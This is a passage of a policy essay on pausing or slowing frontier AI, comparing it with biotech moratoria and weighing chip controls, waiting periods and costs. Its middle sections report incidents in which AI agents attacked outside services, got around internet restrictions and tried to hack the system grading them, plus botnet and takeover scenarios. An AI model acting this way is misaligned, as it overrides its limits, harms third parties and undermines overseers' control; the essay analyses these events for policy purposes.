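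We can apply a version of the removal test by setting aside the objections about what humans are or might become. The safety objections that remain support a moratorium, but not a permanent ban on a technique once researchers have made it safe. Cloning is therefore a better precedent than Asilomar for Sanders and Casar's permanent ban on superintelligence, but only for people who think it is wrong in itself for machines to surpass humans. Even for them, the cases differ, because a cloned or edited child would be human and not a rival to humanity.

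The 2023 pause letter lists cloning, heritable genome modification and gain-of-function research in one footnote, without distinguishing moral objections from physical danger.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The biologists of 1974 worked in a small field, so a meeting of 150 people could include many of its leading researchers. Far more people signed the 2023 pause letter, but few of them could stop a training run. The US government could pause gain-of-function experiments by withholding grants, but withholding AI grants would barely affect companies that rely on private investors.

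Recombinant DNA had no practical uses when the scientists met at Asilomar, whereas AI companies already sell their models to millions of people. Berg argued in a 2008 essay in *Nature* that scientists should settle questions about hazardous research early, because it would be too late once corporate researchers dominated a field.

Biologists also understood the organism they had to contain. Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* describes *E. coli* as perhaps the best-understood species in the world, including our own. Biologists could weaken it so that it would die outside the laboratory, but a stolen AI model will run on any suitable computer. A bacterium also escapes only by accident or through evolution, while AI agents can look for a way out, as some did in 2026.

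The Future of Life Institute made the comparison anyway, arguing in its letter that society had paused other dangerous technologies and could do so again. Defenders of the comparison can accept most of these differences. They can argue that if commercial pressure makes a voluntary halt unlikely, the law should require one. The Think Global Health article calls for legal rules even for mirror life, where little money is at stake. They can also argue that if AI is harder to contain than *E. coli*, there is more reason to be careful. These replies support the case for a halt but do not show that one would work, since none of the precedents involved stopping a large and profitable industry.

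### Irreversibility without agency

Fear of an irreversible spread has been enough to halt research on organisms that have no intentions, though not every halt has stayed in place. Work on recombinant DNA resumed once scientists trusted their containment, and some gain-of-function projects went ahead during the pause because officials thought the results were worth the risk. The scientists who oppose mirror life want a much longer halt because they trust no containment and see little benefit in taking the risk.

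Supporters of a long halt on frontier AI could make their case without assuming that AI is a successor to humanity, but they would have to argue both that containment could fail and that the benefits are available by other means. Containment is harder if an AI system can plan and looks for gaps in it. The second argument is harder to make for AI than for mirror bacteria, because people already use general-purpose models for so many things. The Future of Life Institute answers that controllable tools for specific problems could provide the benefits instead, as ordinary chemistry can provide mirror molecules. A long halt would still forgo any benefits that only a general-purpose model can provide.

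## Developers' halts in 2026 and what a recall could reach

Most of the biologists' halts began before anyone was harmed. OpenAI and Anthropic also halted parts of their work in 2026, but mostly after their models had broken into other organisations' computers or got around internal restrictions. These halts were much smaller than the pauses and bans that campaigners want, but they give some practical evidence on whether developers can correct a frontier model's failure after it happens.

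### OpenAI's halts

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed each job and let some resume under tighter controls.

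OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the wider halt that followed. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned training run for longer and used smaller runs to check its safeguards. It did this because of the July attack and because a new model, Astra, seemed likely to reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI calls "Critical". At that level, a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

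Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of its cyber capabilities. Anthropic had kept Mythos from wide release in April over similar fears, but that limited access to a finished model. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed the Critical rating and judged its safeguards good enough for release.

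On 20 September an agent in another training run got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause would last until OpenAI had done more security testing and confirmed that the gap was closed, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The company said it would never resume training the model involved.

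OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

### Anthropic's halts

Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external evaluations of its models' hacking abilities. It had also paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments (the simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks. Its models had broken into outside organisations during earlier tests.

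No incident prompted the company's next halt. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. Amodei said the company had acted to hold itself to a higher standard of safety, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic used the time to move staff into security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

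Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safeguards could catch up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or can check when it starts. The blogger accepts that some delay probably occurred, because the company had already mentioned it in October in its stock market listing documents, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But new versions of two Anthropic models still went on sale on 9 November, ten days before the listing.

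### The five questions applied to the companies

| Halt | What it stopped | Trigger | What the company had to show | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on new models, and one very large run | The July attack and Astra's hacking ability | Training environments met new security standards | Two weeks for most of the training, 28 August for the large run |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | An agent's unauthorised internet access | The gap was closed and further security tests were done | OpenAI is satisfied |
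| GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release | Poor results in internal tests | Presumably, that the model stays within its scope | OpenAI decides to release it |
| Anthropic, August | External hacking evaluations and riskier training environments | Apparently, break-ins during tests | Presumably, that the work could resume safely | Several weeks for the training environments |
| Anthropic, pretraining | Pretraining of the next model | A judgement that the next model needs better safeguards | Security and alignment meet a higher standard | January, unless Anthropic extends it |
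| Anthropic, release | General release of new frontier models | Concern that safeguards were lagging behind | Safeguards have caught up | Anthropic is satisfied |

In every row, the company itself enforces the halt. OpenAI's September pause looks much like a clinical hold, except that OpenAI judged its own answers. Companies can also change their own rules. Axios notes that in February 2026 Anthropic rolled back its promise to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its means of control.

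### What a recall could reach

How much a recall can achieve depends on where the model runs. A **hosted model** runs on computers that its owner controls, and customers use it over the internet. Unlike a carmaker recalling a faulty car, the owner can withdraw the model from everyone at once, or withdraw only part of it. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and its monitoring system can stop a single task while the rest of the service continues. OpenAI warns that the system will sometimes stop legitimate work.

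Switching off a hosted model prevents further harm from that copy but does not undo what it has already done. If an agent has sent a hospital's patient records to a stranger, the stranger still has them after the shutdown. Thieves might also steal the model's parameters and run it themselves, and its owner could not switch off those copies. UA.News reports that Anthropic is guarding against this by training sensitive models on isolated clusters.

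With an **open-weight model**, the developer can delete the files from its own site and ask other sites to do the same, but it cannot find the copies on private computers. A corrected version helps only people who choose to install it. A recall could therefore still work for a fault that harms the user, because a clinic whose model recommends wrong doses would want to replace it. It would fail against a criminal who wants the model for its skill at hacking banks.

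When a model does harm in training or testing, as in the July attack, there is no product to recall. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its commercial products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, its customers were using models with better safeguards than its own researchers were. The developer can stop the run, isolate it or discard the model, but only if somebody notices the problem in time.

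### Whether the failures were correctable

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported models that did unplanned or forbidden things during tests, including intrusions into websites. The companies have so far stopped these incidents, and Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that none has had significant consequences. People who expect to learn from AI's failures can fairly cite this record.

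OpenAI's experience also shows that learning can be uneven. In August the company described new network controls designed to prevent one compromised job from reaching the internet by itself, but in September an agent found a gap. OpenAI then added two independent layers, either of which would have blocked that route.

The response was also slower than OpenAI had intended. Under its August procedure, staff who received a top-priority alert were expected to pause the activity unless they could rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. In September the run failed to stop automatically, and there was confusion about whether to stop it. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, Business Standard reports. The delay did little damage because the agent spent its time asking a chatbot questions. The same delay could matter a great deal if a model were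 copying itself to other companies' computers.

Amodei fears something of this kind. In September 2026 he wrote that a group of agents as misaligned as those in July, but more capable, might within 6 to 12 months take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). Even if OpenAI switched off the original agents, the hijacked machines would still need cleaning one by one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, though he offers this as a worry, not a calculation. Even if he is right, the world could recover from such a loss, as it has from financial crises. It would justify strict controls on testing, but not a ban of many decades. The 2026 incidents can't settle whether later failures would be beyond repair, because people were able to stop the systems involved.

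### Ordinary failures or unauthorised action

People who regard AI as a normal technology can read these incidents as ordinary engineering failures. In its safety case for the September run, OpenAI assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. The assumption was wrong, and the company corrected it. Training also seems to have improved the models. OpenAI built a simulation of the July evaluation with decoy targets, to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its assigned task. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to reach the decoys in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did.

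On the other reading, the gaps in the restrictions matter less than the fact that the models looked for them. Amodei stresses that the July agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. OpenAI itself classes circumventing restrictions as misalignment. It also said that its training had already correctly penalised the behaviour seen in September. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the model was still in training and penalties take time to change behaviour.

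Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute combines the two readings. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), he says that companies "have already lost control of their products". He asks for licences before development and before release, liability for companies, criminal liability for executives, and a halt to recursive self-improvement. Most of these are remedies for dangerous products, although he justifies them by a loss of control.

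Both readings can be true of the same event, since an escape requires both a gap in security and a model that tries to exploit it. But they lead to different expectations, which developers could test by counting attempted escapes as well as successful ones. If the failures are ordinary, attempts should become rarer as training improves, even in situations unlike those developers have prepared for. If there is a deeper problem, attempts should persist or increase as models become more capable, take a new form whenever developers block an old one, or disappear only when a model can tell that it is being tested.

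OpenAI's results for Astra only weakly favour the first reading. The company ran the tests itself and modelled one on an incident it already knew about. Within weeks it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for straying outside its scope, so the improvement may not have carried over to the next model. Outsiders would also need to know how many runs the companies carry out and how many near misses they record, because four escapes in a thousand runs would be a very different finding from four in a hundred million.

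### The employees' letter and Amodei's September plan

IFP, an American think tank, counts more than 1,300 signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", the AI employees' statement of July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. They did not call for an immediate slowdown, so someone who thinks one will probably be unnecessary could still sign.

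Amodei took up the phrase in September and argued for actually slowing down. He said pausing had made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By 2026 models could do both, and researchers could learn from them. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

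Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

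### The November proposals

In November Amodei proposed a law for frontier companies, built on five principles:

- **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess the dangers whenever they began to train a new frontier model or to use it internally.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
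- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** Companies would have to wait before using a new model to build more capable ones.
- **Pacing.** A model that crossed certain thresholds of ability could not go ahead without matching improvements in safety.

Amodei prefers these thresholds to limits on computing power but gives no figures for them, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He wants compliance to be mandatory, as it is for aircraft and medicines. He would also keep existing product liability, so a company that obeyed the new law could still be sued for carelessness.

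Amodei still opposes a full stop, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he writes, "we would stop". The reason about authoritarian states would be much weaker if those states stopped too. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country.

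### What a waiting period would do

The waiting period would initially be 60 to 90 days, and an expert agency could lengthen it. Suppose a company finishes Model B on 1 March while its researchers are using the older Model A. Under a 60-day rule, they could use Model B for safety work but would have to keep using Model A to develop Model C until 30 April. The company would lose only the extra help Model B could have given with Model C during that time.

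This is why the delay might be modest. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives that group's own estimates:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 60-day wait | 126 days until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
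| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months until AI research is fully automated, and 3.5 to 5 months until nearly all office work is (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait | 37 days until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous abilities (Lifland) |

These figures come from the same group's modelling, so they are not independent evidence for one another, and Lifland stresses how uncertain his are. They also depend on the assumption that AI will soon greatly speed up its own development. Still, a delay of 126 days is well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

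Anthropic has adopted only a 14-day wait, as an experiment. The Tech Trenches blogger objects that the company will decide which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt. The same project can easily advance both safety and capabilities. For example, a tool that finds errors in a model's reasoning could help researchers detect deception and also train a smarter model.

### Which premise a speed limit needs

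Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. A reactor can run out of control without having goals, and so could a research process in which each model helped to build a better one faster than people could check the results. The case for the waiting period therefore depends on the loss-of-control premise, and it would be just as strong if no AI system ever had goals of its own.

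Some evidence suggests that the process has begun. According to The Straits Times, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. But faster progress is not yet a loss of control, and Amodei says that AI cannot build more capable models without human involvement.

The premise that AI is a product can justify part of the rule. If Model B tends to write code with hidden security flaws, and engineers immediately use it to write the training software for Model C, the flaws could spread before anyone finds them. A careful manufacturer would test a new machine before using it to make others. This is a reason to wait until the tests are finished, however long they take. A fixed waiting period is cruder, but an inspector could check it more easily.

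If AI is a successor to humanity, a speed limit has the same weakness as the six-month pause of 2023, because it only delays AI displacing humans unless people use the time to prevent it.

Altman and Brockman propose a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, with proof of adequate safeguards required before each new threshold. They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The main test at the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor the models, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Although the limit compares AI with people, it is meant to keep people in control, so it too depends on the loss-of-control premise.

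### Replies from people who want a halt

The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. In September he understood Amodei to be suggesting a slowdown to 50, though Häggström thought the only safe course was to stop the car. After reading about the 14 days, he decided that 85 was closer to what Amodei was suggesting (Häggström 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Bernie Sanders uses a similar image, saying that a driver racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes.

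The comparison is persuasive if AI could cause a failure that nobody could correct, because a slower car still goes over a cliff if the driver sees it too late. If the danger increases gradually, slowing down is sensible because developers can still stop later. Amodei is relying on tests and evaluators to detect the danger in time.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that they could. Common Dreams reports their argument that nobody knows how to determine reliably how dangerous a model may become, so regulation that judged models one at a time would give companies "a stamp of approval" while they continued dangerously. This is a serious objection to Amodei's thresholds, which depend on reliable tests. It is a weaker objection to the waiting period, which doesn't require anyone to judge what a model can do.

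Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the United States' lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as he could without losing. His proposal is much closer to Amodei's position than the permanent ban in the Sanders and Casar bill is.

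Amodei's best argument for slowing down also supports a halt. He says extra time is valuable now because researchers can learn so much from current models. They could keep studying those models during a halt, while nobody built more dangerous ones. He could answer that the hardest problems may appear only in stronger models, but Scher and colleagues give that as a reason not to build them.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with many of the proposals in Amodei's essay but doubts that Anthropic will support them in Congress. He says the only federal bill Anthropic has backed was an industry draft from October, which would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it posed an imminent catastrophe. Amodei now says federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, and that he will make passing his five principles one of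 his top priorities. Bullock suggests drafting the bill the essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it would support it.

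## Whether a halt could be enforced, and what it would cost

Anthropic and OpenAI can end their halts whenever they choose. A halt that binds every developer would need a government to enforce it, and a worldwide halt would need enforcement by several governments that distrust one another. Critics doubt this could work without too great a sacrifice. Defenders reply that AI depends on equipment that is unusually easy to police.

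### Know-how and copying

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a halt could not be enforced. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to get, yet limiting the weapons' spread still took a treaty, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Kapoor and Narayanan see no such physical bottleneck in AI. The core techniques are well known, rival states can match the best models within months, and open-weight models are also only months behind.

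Kapoor and Narayanan expect controls to become ever harsher, and perhaps to restrict what researchers may publish, because people would soon be able to download an equivalent of a banned model. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could still defeat these controls, and a society that had relied on them instead of building resilience would be badly prepared.

Developers who are behind catch up faster when they can build on the leaders' work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six or seven months behind American ones, but estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if they had no American work to draw on. Chinese developers train models on the output of American ones, copy methods that others have tested, and buy training data after its price has fallen. The short gap is therefore good evidence that governments would struggle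 to contain an ability that already exists, but weaker evidence that they could not stop anyone from creating the next one.

### Chips as the bottleneck

Supporters of a halt answer that the supply of advanced chips is a physical bottleneck for AI. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print them. One machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Mint, and its mirrors come from a single German firm, Zeiss. Scher and colleagues add that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and that probably only two or three plants can manufacture most of them. China is building its own supply chain but still needs components from abroad.

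Training a frontier model also takes many chips. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. To go well beyond Astra in secret, a developer violating a halt would have to hide even more chips or disguise their use for months.

Inspectors could watch both the factories and the chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using satellite images and electricity readings to confirm that a factory has shut down. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They think the United States could introduce these checks in about a year.

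However, current export controls have gaps. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024. That exceeds Fithian's minimum for Astra, although the smuggled chips were probably less powerful. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* describes a planned American rule against renting through Thailand and Singapore, and quotes a lawyer who doubts that the Commerce Department has the power to enforce it.

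These leaks are a serious problem for a halt that the United States tries to impose on China, but less so if China has joined the halt, because its government would then have a reason to help find the chips.

### The hardwired pause

The October 2026 proposal for a hardwired pause focuses on the chips themselves. Running a finished model to answer questions or do tasks is called **inference**. During training, a chip also has to work out how each of the model's parameters should change. An inference-only chip would restrict the operations needed for this, so that even a large number of such chips would be impractical for training a frontier model.

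The pause would last about ten years and work as follows:

1. Governments find and register the existing chips that can train frontier models, and check that nobody uses them for this.
2. Factories stop making such chips and produce inference-only chips instead, which run approved models.
3. Owners phase out the old chips as the new ones arrive.

AI Central's *Hardwired* describes an extreme example of an inference-only chip, the HC1 from the Toronto company Taalas. The chip has a small language model with 8 billion parameters permanently built into its circuits. Taalas claimed the chip runs this model 74 times as fast as an Nvidia H200, but nobody had independently tested this. At the same density, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 125 such chips.

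Companies now have little reason to buy hardware built for a single model, because a better model soon replaces it. The paper predicts that a pause would remove this drawback. Its proposal would also allow internationally governed research sites where scientists could use chips capable of training AI for declared work.

Krueger (2026), a co-author of the plan, writes in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that it does not require trusting China, because inference-only chips could not advance the frontier even if someone stole them. But the plan does require China's cooperation. Holliday, another co-author, says they studied only a case in which China and the United States both want to pause, provided each can verify that the other is pausing.

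#### Finding the old chips

Krueger writes that an analysis suggests governments could locate and control more than 99.9 per cent of existing chips. Fithian points out that businesses record such expensive equipment in their accounts and claim tax deductions for it.

Even so, the remainder could matter. If the world had 20 million suitable chips, the missing 0.1 per cent would be 20,000. They would probably belong to many owners, but a government that hid them all in one place would have a fifth as many chips as Astra was trained on. If training became three times as efficient each year, then after about a year and a half those chips could train an equivalent model in the same time Astra took.

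#### Making the new ones

Engineers have not shown that they can make every inference-only chip unsuitable for training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of such chips as medium and estimates they would take one to four years. It warns that people could probably adapt some of today's inference chips for training easily.

Until the new chips replaced the old ones, the pause would depend on inspections. Inspectors might rerun a random sample of a data centre's declared work to see whether they got the same results. They would also have to check that the owner was not doing undeclared work. Fithian admits that the tools for these checks are still in development. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, supports work on such checks but warns against devoting most technical and political effort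 to them.

#### What inference can still do

A pause on training would not stop AI from becoming more capable. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that a model trained below a legal threshold can sometimes perform like a frontier model if it is given more computing power when it runs. For example, it could write a thousand versions of a program, test them all and keep the best. Fast chips built only for running models would make this cheaper.

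Holliday says that inference-only chips would prevent AI from recursively improving itself by training new models. But an existing model running on those chips could still look for better training methods, which someone with hidden chips could then apply. Limits on what approved models may do could address this, but inspectors would then have to examine the content of the models' work.

Building a model into a chip also makes faults harder to repair. The owner of an ordinary hosted model can replace it everywhere with a software update, but replacing a model built into a chip means replacing the hardware. The HC1 accepts small add-ons that adjust the model's behaviour. These could fix some faults, but a malicious user might use them to remove safeguards.

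#### Keeping both countries in

An article in Mint argues that the United States and China would be in a repeated game, so a government that cheated might gain at first but lose more later, when the other side found out and the agreement collapsed. Many trade agreements survive for the same reason, without a world police force to enforce them.

Like Miotti's case for a treaty, this argument is weakest for a government that expects to control superintelligence, because permanent dominance would protect it from later punishment. The argument is stronger if better AI would bring only an ordinary commercial advantage.

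### How a fixed compute limit wears out

Training methods improve, so developers need less compute each year to reach the same level of ability. Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, and the law forbids training above 10²⁴. The model is 100 times over the limit. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time until a developer can legally train an equally capable model is:

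years = log(100) ÷ log(*r*)

This is about 4.2 years (2 ÷ 0.477) if the fall is threefold each year, and about 2.6 years (2 ÷ 0.778) if it is sixfold.

The same calculation shows how many chips a secret project would need to match Astra, if training originally took 100,000 chips and the project had equally good chips and the same amount of time:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until the model fits under 10²⁴ FLOP | Chips needed after 5 years | Chips needed after 10 years |
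|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 | 3,125 | 98 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 412 | 2 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 13 | Fewer than 1 |

Nobody knows whether such rapid gains could continue for a decade, so the later figures are not realistic forecasts. But they show that a ten-year pause cannot rely only on the difficulty of hiding 100,000 chips. The hardwired pause proposal acknowledges that cheating could become easier to hide as training becomes more efficient.

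Scher and colleagues use the threefold rate, and the other two show how much the calculation depends on that choice. Researchers estimate such rates by comparing models from different years, so the result can vary with which ability they test and whether they count better training data. The estimates also come from a period when developers had a growing number of chips for experiments. A halt would take many of those chips away, which could slow progress, though AI systems that do research could speed it up. The calculation also leaves out gains from using more compute at inference.

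As long as methods keep improving, a government can preserve the effect of a limit only by lowering it or by slowing the improvement. Lowering it would affect ever smaller developers. After about 4.2 years at the threefold rate, the limit would have to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP to be equally strict, and it would then cover many projects that nobody considers dangerous today. The MIRI draft therefore restricts research as well. If its restrictions cut the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold, the same reduction would be needed after about 11 years instead of 4.2.

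Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction of ever harsher controls is largely right, at least for a long halt. Chips are a bottleneck, but controlling them gains only a limited amount of time. To gain more, governments would have to control ideas, which can spread without being shipped. Inspectors could still catch large experiments, because these need chips, but they would have much more trouble catching a mathematician who worked out a better method on paper.

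### Pausing alone

Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain only six months. ChinaTalk is more optimistic about milder measures, because American developers have roughly 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, and Chinese developers would have less to copy if the Americans slowed down. It expects limits on the compute American companies use to reduce their lead but probably not eliminate it. Delaying only the release of models might not reduce the lead at all.

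This reasoning applies to a slowdown more than to a full stop. If American companies stopped for several years, Chinese ones could overtake them even without anything to copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) compares the options in a mathematical model in which the country that is behind can catch up in 12 months. Under the model's main assumptions, the chance of a global catastrophe is 2.3 per cent if both countries pause for 36 months, and 29 per cent if the leader pauses alone at the best moment. These percentages depend on assumed levels of danger and an assumed catch-up time, so they do not measure the real risk, but they illustrate how much more a joint pause could achieve if both sides kept to it.

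*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a policy that a single country could try first. Companies would report how they use their compute, auditors would check the reports, and companies would then have to move most of the compute they spend on making AI more capable to other uses, such as safety research and serving customers. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by a year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to arrange something more durable.

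### What each side counts as a cost

#### Benefits forgone

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up useful AI abilities, end the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Even talk of a slowdown lowered share prices. On the Monday after Amodei's September essay, Nvidia fell 3 per cent, Intel 6 per cent and OpenAI's shareholder SoftBank 11 per cent, according to the L.A. Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). But these falls reflect what investors expect to lose, which can differ greatly from the loss to society. An analyst told the newspaper that a pause on new models would not slow growth much, because companies could keep selling existing ones.

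How much society would lose from a pause depends on what the next models would have done. If AI is a normal technology, organisations will need years to make full use of existing models, so society would lose relatively little from a short pause on training. If new models would soon lead to cures for major diseases, even a year's delay could result in many deaths. People who expect AI to change the world quickly therefore have to accept both that it is more dangerous and that society would lose more by pausing it.

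#### Concentrated power

A halt would protect the companies that already own the best models. According to the hardwired pause proposal, these companies could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position. Officials would also gain power if chips could run only approved models. For instance, a government might refuse to approve a model because it criticised the president, and nobody could run that model on the new chips.

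#### Intrusive inspection

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China to regulate AI. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and submit to inspections. The essay compares this with the rules that American factories and pharmacies follow for addictive medicines such as Xanax, and argues that those rules have not turned the country into a police state. Its author guesses that the rules for chips would raise their price by a few per cent.

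The comparison works for registration and inspection, but Plan A goes further. Its chips would eventually let either government stop a data centre's work at any time, whereas no foreign government can close an American pharmacy. Controls on research would be more intrusive still. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a proposal to let American and Chinese inspectors into AI companies, where they could read internal messages, work logs and code. The inspectors could enforce detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems that do AI research by themselves, but they could also learn trade secrets, a risk Scher and colleagues acknowledge in their own plan.

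#### A pause that backfires

A halt does not remove the danger from models that already exist. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives the risk added by a pause as *δ* × *w*, where *δ* is the length of the pause in months and *w* is the monthly risk of keeping the current model. If nobody learns anything during the pause and computing power does not grow, the pause only adds this risk.

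The result changes if computing power keeps growing. In one scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the total risk while developers wait, but later reduces it by 0.201 because they have more compute and pass through the later, more dangerous stages faster. A pause that begins after about month 13 increases the risk. The calculation assumes that going twice as fast is only twice as dangerous. If doubling the speed more than doubles the danger, the rush after a pause could increase the total risk. The AI Futures Project has a similar worry about an international agreement that leaves large amounts of compute unused until it ends.

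Few training-capable chips would remain at the end of the hardwired pause, so it would largely avoid such a rush, but it also might not produce the saving in this scenario. Its value would depend on what people did with the ten years, such as solving alignment problems or improving defences against cyberattacks and engineered viruses.

### How large the averted harm must be

A halt is worth its cost if the harm it prevents, multiplied by how much it reduces the chance of that harm, exceeds everything people give up. Suppose that the world economy produces $100 trillion a year, and that a ten-year halt would reduce this by 1 per cent. The halt would cost $10 trillion. These are imaginary round numbers, but they show how much the answer depends on the kind of harm:

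| Harm | Assumed loss | What the halt would have to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| A huge cyberattack | $500 billion | Prevent 20 such attacks |
| An engineered pandemic | $20 trillion | Cut its probability by 50 percentage points |
| A permanent loss of control that ends the economy | $3,000 trillion, counting only 30 years of output | Cut its probability by a third of a percentage point |

Kapoor and Narayanan would object that nobody can estimate these probabilities. This matters in the last row, where the loss is so large that guesses of 0.1 per cent and 1 per cent lead to opposite decisions, and we have no record of similar events to help us choose between them. The calculation also leaves out the risks that the halt itself creates. If enforcing it raised the chance of a nuclear war by a third of a percentage point, the benefit in the last row could disappear.

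A halt should also be compared with the next best measure, not with doing nothing. If closer checks on orders of synthetic DNA removed most of the extra risk of a pandemic, a halt could remove only what was left. It would do little about harm from models already in use. Most harms of the product type are therefore reasons for less burdensome measures, such as delaying the release of a model that is good at hacking, or stopping unsafe tests.

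Product-type harms could justify a wider halt if those measures failed. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is published, so a government might reasonably stop the training of a model that would help people make a virus if it could not reliably prevent the model's release. Several such dangers might even justify a hardwired pause of a few years, provided that China took part and people could still use existing models. Supporters of that pause would need to show that resilience could not improve quickly enough, but they would not need to fear a loss of control.

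Decades of limits on research, or military strikes on data centres, would be justified only by a serious chance of something irreparable, such as a permanent loss of control over AI. People who doubt the risk is that serious have good reason to reject such measures, even if they would work.

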